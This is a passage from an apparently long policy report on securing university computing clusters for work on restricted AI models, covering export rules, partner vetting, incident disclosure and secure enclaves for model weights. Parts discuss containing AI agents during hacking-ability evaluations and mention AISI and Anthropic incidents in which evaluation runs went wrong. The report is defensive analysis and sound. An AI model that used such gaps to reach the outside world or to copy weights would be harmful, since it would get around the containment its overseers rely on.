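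Replication poses a similar problem. Another team can repeat an evaluation only if it has the questions and the exact model, and preferably the transcripts. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, these may be the harmful parts. The first team can publish its methods and scores and show the full record to a few named reviewers, much as AISI and Anthropic limited who could read their unredacted transcripts. This allows some checking, but only by people the team or its partners have chosen.

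Openness and security conflict most clearly over software. Guo's slides from April 2024 list problems from the minutes of NIST's working group on cluster security. The group considered two standard controls unreasonable for clusters. One was accounting for all software, which it called "impossible", and the other was stopping users from installing their own. These objections didn't come only from academics. At the workshop NIST held with the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2023, 41 per cent of the roughly 100 participants came from government and 33 per cent from universities.

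Small teams also struggle to watch a cluster at all hours. Davenport's first question to his incident team was whether it would work "24/7 or 9–5". Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. Five people would be a seventh of the team that runs Isambard-AI.

Most of this evidence comes from people who run clusters or write policy for them. It shows that the conflicts are real but gives little idea of how much research the controls would prevent.

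### What openness is worth

Outsiders sometimes find what a company has missed, as the Toronto group did when it got past the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended as a defense against Rowhammer. The researchers used cards that anyone can buy or rent, and they didn't need NVIDIA's permission to publish. A university group testing a restricted model is in a weaker position because the developer decides how much of the model the group can see and may also limit what it publishes.

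Published methods also let readers resolve contradictions, such as the one between the two studies of confidential training on several GPUs. If the teams had not described their set-ups, a centre might have rejected the technology because of a figure that doesn't apply to current hardware.

Restrictions can also reduce the number of people available to do the work. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, reports that the US government now wants to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security. A year earlier, its National Security Strategy had said that global talent "undercuts American workers". The government evidently thinks it can recruit this talent and protect research at the same time, since the new strategy aims to do both.

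The United States has long left fundamental research unrestricted. NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, set the policy that the results of such research should stay open as far as possible and that the government should classify whatever needs to be secret. Export rules similarly exempt, in general, results that researchers are free to publish. This approach has the advantage of clearly separating classified work, which has guards and cleared staff, from open work. But a model that can break into computers may be dangerous to publish even if it isn't classified, and the directive doesn't clearly provide for that case. The export exemption also covers what researchers produce, so it wouldn't automatically cover weights that a company had lent them in confidence.

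### The case for restriction

A university can't recall a copied model the way it can correct a bad paper. A collaborator with a valid account can copy a model without stealing a key or exploiting a kernel flaw, and someone who was trustworthy when they joined may later come under pressure from a government or a creditor. Better logins and faster patching don't address this risk, but vetting and limits on membership might.

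Vetting would have done little to prevent the intrusions at Bath and Fugaku, however, because Bath's intruders used real researchers' accounts and Fugaku's came in through a web page. Nationality is also a crude guide to who will steal. A rule against partners from one country excludes many honest people, and a thief with a stolen login can get around it. It makes more sense to vet individuals for access to a particular model than to exclude whole groups from the cluster.

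Hazardous results are a separate matter, because publishing them helps attackers no matter who the researchers are. Security researchers already have a reasonable compromise for fixable flaws. The Toronto group, for example, warned NVIDIA months before describing its latest attack and planned to release the code later still. The same schedule could work for an evaluation in which a model finds a software flaw, but it doesn't work for weapons such as toxins, because no manufacturer can patch them.

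### Export rules in late 2026

US export law briefly contained a rule written for weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that it exempted open models, along with closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

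operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have used about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered our 140 GB model even if its developer had never released it.

The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. A new rule came into force on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it removes most of the old rule, including the export classification for weights. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change. General restrictions on dealing with sanctioned countries and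 listed organisations remain.

The new rule is stricter about computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for US-controlled AI chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Isambard-AI's GPUs, 14 per cent of the machine. A Chinese student using a few nodes at Bristol is far below this threshold and belongs to a British institution. A national centre that planned to give a partner in Beijing a very large allocation would need legal advice, particularly since the rule refers to "companies" in some places and an "entity" in others.

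The law also distinguishes between using software and receiving a copy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that the US government has historically not treated the use of software on a US server by someone abroad as an export, if the user doesn't download the software or receive controlled technology. The new rule narrows but doesn't entirely overturn this position. A foreign colleague who sends questions to a model in the United States is therefore in a different legal position from one who receives the weights. Remote use is also safer, so a university has two reasons to prefer it.

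By 2025, Britain and the EU had not adopted export controls specifically for model weights. Both require licences to export listed "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military uses, and both treat sending a controlled file abroad as an export. They exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public, but they can still require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is meant for weapons of mass destruction.

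### Rules about people and partners

NSF, the main US funder of basic science, has focused on who may take part in research. Its letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announced a ban on using NSF money for research with organisations on US restricted lists or with their employees. A project's senior researchers could not hold a post at a listed organisation or take its funding, and universities would have to find and stop any forbidden collaboration before spending the grant. NSF had previously decided such cases one by one, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026).

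NSF planned to introduce the ban, together with new grant rules, during the financial year that began in October 2026. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that by 4 December the agency had dropped some of its most controversial proposals for those rules. Research organisations still warned that the rest could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. *New Trump administration rules on federal science funding* (Salem) reports that wider changes to federal grants would also restrict publication, conferences and foreign partnerships.

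Larger US universities also need a formal research security programme. COGR, an association of research institutions, puts the threshold at $50 million a year in federal support for science and engineering. UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies* lists four parts of such a programme for universities funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH): cybersecurity, foreign travel security, general training, and export-control training where appropriate.

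Deadlines differ between agencies. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* explains that universities have 18 months to certify after each agency's standard takes effect, so some deadlines could fall in early 2027. NIH originally planned to apply its policy from 25 January 2026, but UMaine's *Training for Research Security* gives the training requirement a start date of 25 May. There was still no cybersecurity standard in September 2025.

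These programmes cover choosing a partner much more than protecting a computer. Guo noted in 2024 that NSF-funded clusters had no formal compliance requirement, because the agency preferred encouraging good security to auditing it. A university could probably follow every rule about foreign partners and still keep a borrowed model in a folder that 2,000 people can read. For now, the developer's contract probably protects the weights more than any research-security rule does.

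Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires postgraduates and researchers from many countries to get clearance before working on certain sensitive subjects. The National Security and Investment Act also lets ministers block transfers of sensitive technology. In 2022 they used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, so a licence for a university's own AI model could conceivably face the same scrutiny. EU governments agreed a non-binding recommendation on research security in 2024, which calls for universities to assess the risks of international partnerships.

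### What centres keep quiet after a break-in

Universities share their research more readily than their security failures. Guo's slides list the obstacles: institutions work in silos, have different machines and obligations, and consider some information too sensitive to publish. Singapore's government gave a similar reason for withholding its two investigation reports. Centres may also worry about embarrassment, lawsuits or police inquiries, though they seldom say so.

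They most often withhold how the intruders got in. This mattered in practice at Bath, because nobody could tell Davenport's team whether a newer operating system would close the hole. Someone else may have known, since staff at another UK centre had identified the intruders' files a week earlier.

Secrecy also makes it hard to decide what to spend money on. Multi-factor login should come first if most intruders use stolen keys, but a centre might do better to buy a second set of head nodes if most exploit unpatched kernels. With only a handful of detailed accounts from several countries, nobody can estimate the proportions with much confidence.

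Silence is reasonable while other clusters remain vulnerable and no fix exists. The case for it weakens once a fix is out, because the attackers already know the method and those who don't are mostly defenders. Even then, some centres patch only once a year, so it makes sense to tell operators before the public. A centre could privately share the names of affected accounts and traces of the intrusion with them within hours, then publish the cause when most other centres have had time to update. Davenport calls for a national rethink of emergency communications, which would at least give operators an official channel for these private warnings.

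AISI and Anthropic reported their 2026 incidents in more detail than most supercomputing centres have reported theirs, including how many runs went wrong and what mistakes they had made themselves. Their failures involved test design and internet access, which are safer to discuss than an unpatched flaw, but the problem at Fugaku also resulted from a combination of settings. A university that borrows a model should check that its contract allows it to warn other centres. Otherwise the developer could delay a warning about stolen keys to avoid bad publicity.

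### How an enclave works

An enclave lets a university keep its main cluster open and apply strict rules to a few projects. The University of California, Riverside, runs one in the cloud, mainly for defence-funded research and other work that has to meet SP 800-171. UCR Research Computing's *UCR Secure Research Enclave* sets out how a project gets in:

1. Staff read the project's contract or data agreement.
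2. The researchers and the university's security office write a data security plan.
3. The project signs an agreement to pay for what it uses.
4. Everyone who will have access, including the project's leader, attends a training session.
5. Staff create an isolated workspace and issue the logins.

UCR Research Computing's *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol* allows data to enter by only one route. A researcher named in the data agreement logs in with a second factor, passes through a jump host to a monitored transfer node, and downloads the data from its owner straight into encrypted storage. The protocol forbids researchers from downloading it to a laptop, an external disk or an ordinary campus server, even briefly. Computing staff can't do the transfer for the researcher unless the agreement names them too. The owner gives the decryption passphrase by phone to a designated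 security lead, who joins the researcher for a live session to unlock the data.

This arrangement would suit borrowed weights quite well, because the file would never touch the shared cluster and nobody could unlock it alone. Once unlocked, however, the file is readable inside the enclave, so an approved researcher could still try to take it out.

The training session covers the rules for taking data out, but the protocol covers only what comes in. Secure services for health data often have staff check each result for details that could identify a patient. *Secure Research Environments Series Design Phase* (Armbruster, 2026) lists control of outgoing data as one of the foundations of every enclave. The article summarises eight webinars and workshops run by Internet2, a US university network organisation. These events compared six kinds of enclave, from remote desktops to secure batch clusters,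 and found no single best design.

Operators from four institutions described lessons from running their enclaves. Most kept their enclaves self-contained, with few links to the campus, and researchers worked through a remote desktop or private connection that kept their laptops outside the security boundary. One institution nearly lost such a connection because its networking staff didn't know the enclave depended on it. The same institution learned to write "this version or higher" in its security documents, because naming an exact version had blocked patches. Another used the university's central cloud account and had to coordinate with eight departments.

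### Capacity, cost and waiting

| Service | Main purpose | Where the work runs | What users pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Utah | Health, genomic, government and other restricted data | Amazon's cloud | No price announced |
| UC Riverside | Defence and other data under SP 800-171 | Google's cloud | $135 to start and $407 a year, plus computing and storage |
| San Diego Supercomputer Center | NIH health and genomic data | A shared campus cluster | Pay as they go, or buy their own nodes |
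| NAIRR Secure | Research with sensitive data | Several enclaves and secure machines | Nothing, for approved pilot projects |

Utah launched its enclave on 29 June 2026. Amazon (2026) says it adds to the university's existing secure systems, with a central office to help researchers choose between them and budget for the cost. The university also has open and secure computing on its own premises and a $50 million AI system from HPE and NVIDIA, according to a University of Utah presentation. Amazon's announcement is promotional and describes what the enclave should do, so it does not yet show how well the enclave works.

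San Diego brought its shared cluster up to SP 800-171 instead of building a separate enclave. *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research* (Bruch, 2026) reports that staff reviewed controls and data handling across the whole machine. Users can buy time or their own nodes, and both options meet the standard. This avoids the cost of a second system, but RAND's SL3 also requires dedicated machines for weights. A project's own nodes would come closer to meeting that requirement, although they would probably still share storage and management systems with other users.

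Utah, Riverside and San Diego give no GPU numbers or waiting times in these announcements and guides, so a researcher can't tell whether a 140 GB model would fit or how soon it could run. Riverside's administrative fees are small, at $542 for the first year. If a cloud GPU cost $3 an hour, running our model on two of them would cost $60 for a ten-hour test and about $53,000 for a year. The university pays for the staff who set up and secure the enclave. One operator in Internet2's series advised others to consider buying or renting unless they had a strong reason to build, because the costs of people, equipment and licences are ongoing.

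Delays in access matter more for model weights than for medical records. A genomic dataset will be just as useful after three months of paperwork, but by then an open model may have caught up with the borrowed one. NAIRR pilot projects are also meant to finish within a year, so a three-month delay would use up a quarter of that time. A university that expects to borrow models should prepare the agreements, training and workspace before it receives one.

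### What weights and evaluations would need

Utah, Riverside and San Diego built their services for health, defence and other regulated data. Utah also accepts data restricted by a sponsor, which might include borrowed model weights, though it may not have designed the enclave to protect them.

NAIRR Secure, led by the US Department of Energy and NIH, has a similar focus. It brings together existing enclaves and privacy tools and is meant to develop requirements for a permanent service. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes how an Oak Ridge National Laboratory project used NAIRR Secure to develop AI models that write cancer reports, while dealing with restrictions on medical records. The wider NAIRR pilot comes closer to AI evaluation, because OpenMined offers its researchers tools to test models on private questions without revealing the questions. These tools protect the test set, but they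 don't protect the model weights or contain agents.

An existing enclave would need several changes before it could do all three:

- **Outgoing data.** A reviewer can recognise a patient's name in a table, but can't tell by looking whether a large file of numbers contains part of a model. The enclave therefore needs a firm limit on volume as well as a human check on small, hazardous results.
- **The cloud company.** SL3 bars third-party services from the weights. A developer might accept a cloud enclave with confidential computing, whole servers reserved for the project and its own key server, but it would have to agree to this explicitly.
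- **Agents.** The usual enclave keeps outsiders away from data. In a test of hacking ability, it also has to keep the agent away from the outside world, including the transfer node and the accounts that control the cloud service. Cloud enclaves have one advantage here, because they can create and delete virtual machines easily.
- **Publication.** NAIRR's expectation of open results needs a written exception for hazardous evaluations. Somebody outside the project should decide when it applies, so that researchers can't use it to hide a disappointing result.
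- **Night cover.** An analysis of medical records can usually wait until morning if something goes wrong. An agent can't, so the enclave needs someone on call or a rule that stops every run when staff go home.

Few universities will borrow enough restricted models to justify building all this themselves. A small number of national enclaves could pool specialists and overnight staff, and developers would have fewer sites to inspect. The enclaves would also be more attractive targets, since one intrusion could expose several developers' models, so each project would still need its own storage and keys. NAIRR Secure is a natural place to try this in the United States because it is meant to produce the requirements for a permanent service, and those could cover model weights and agents.
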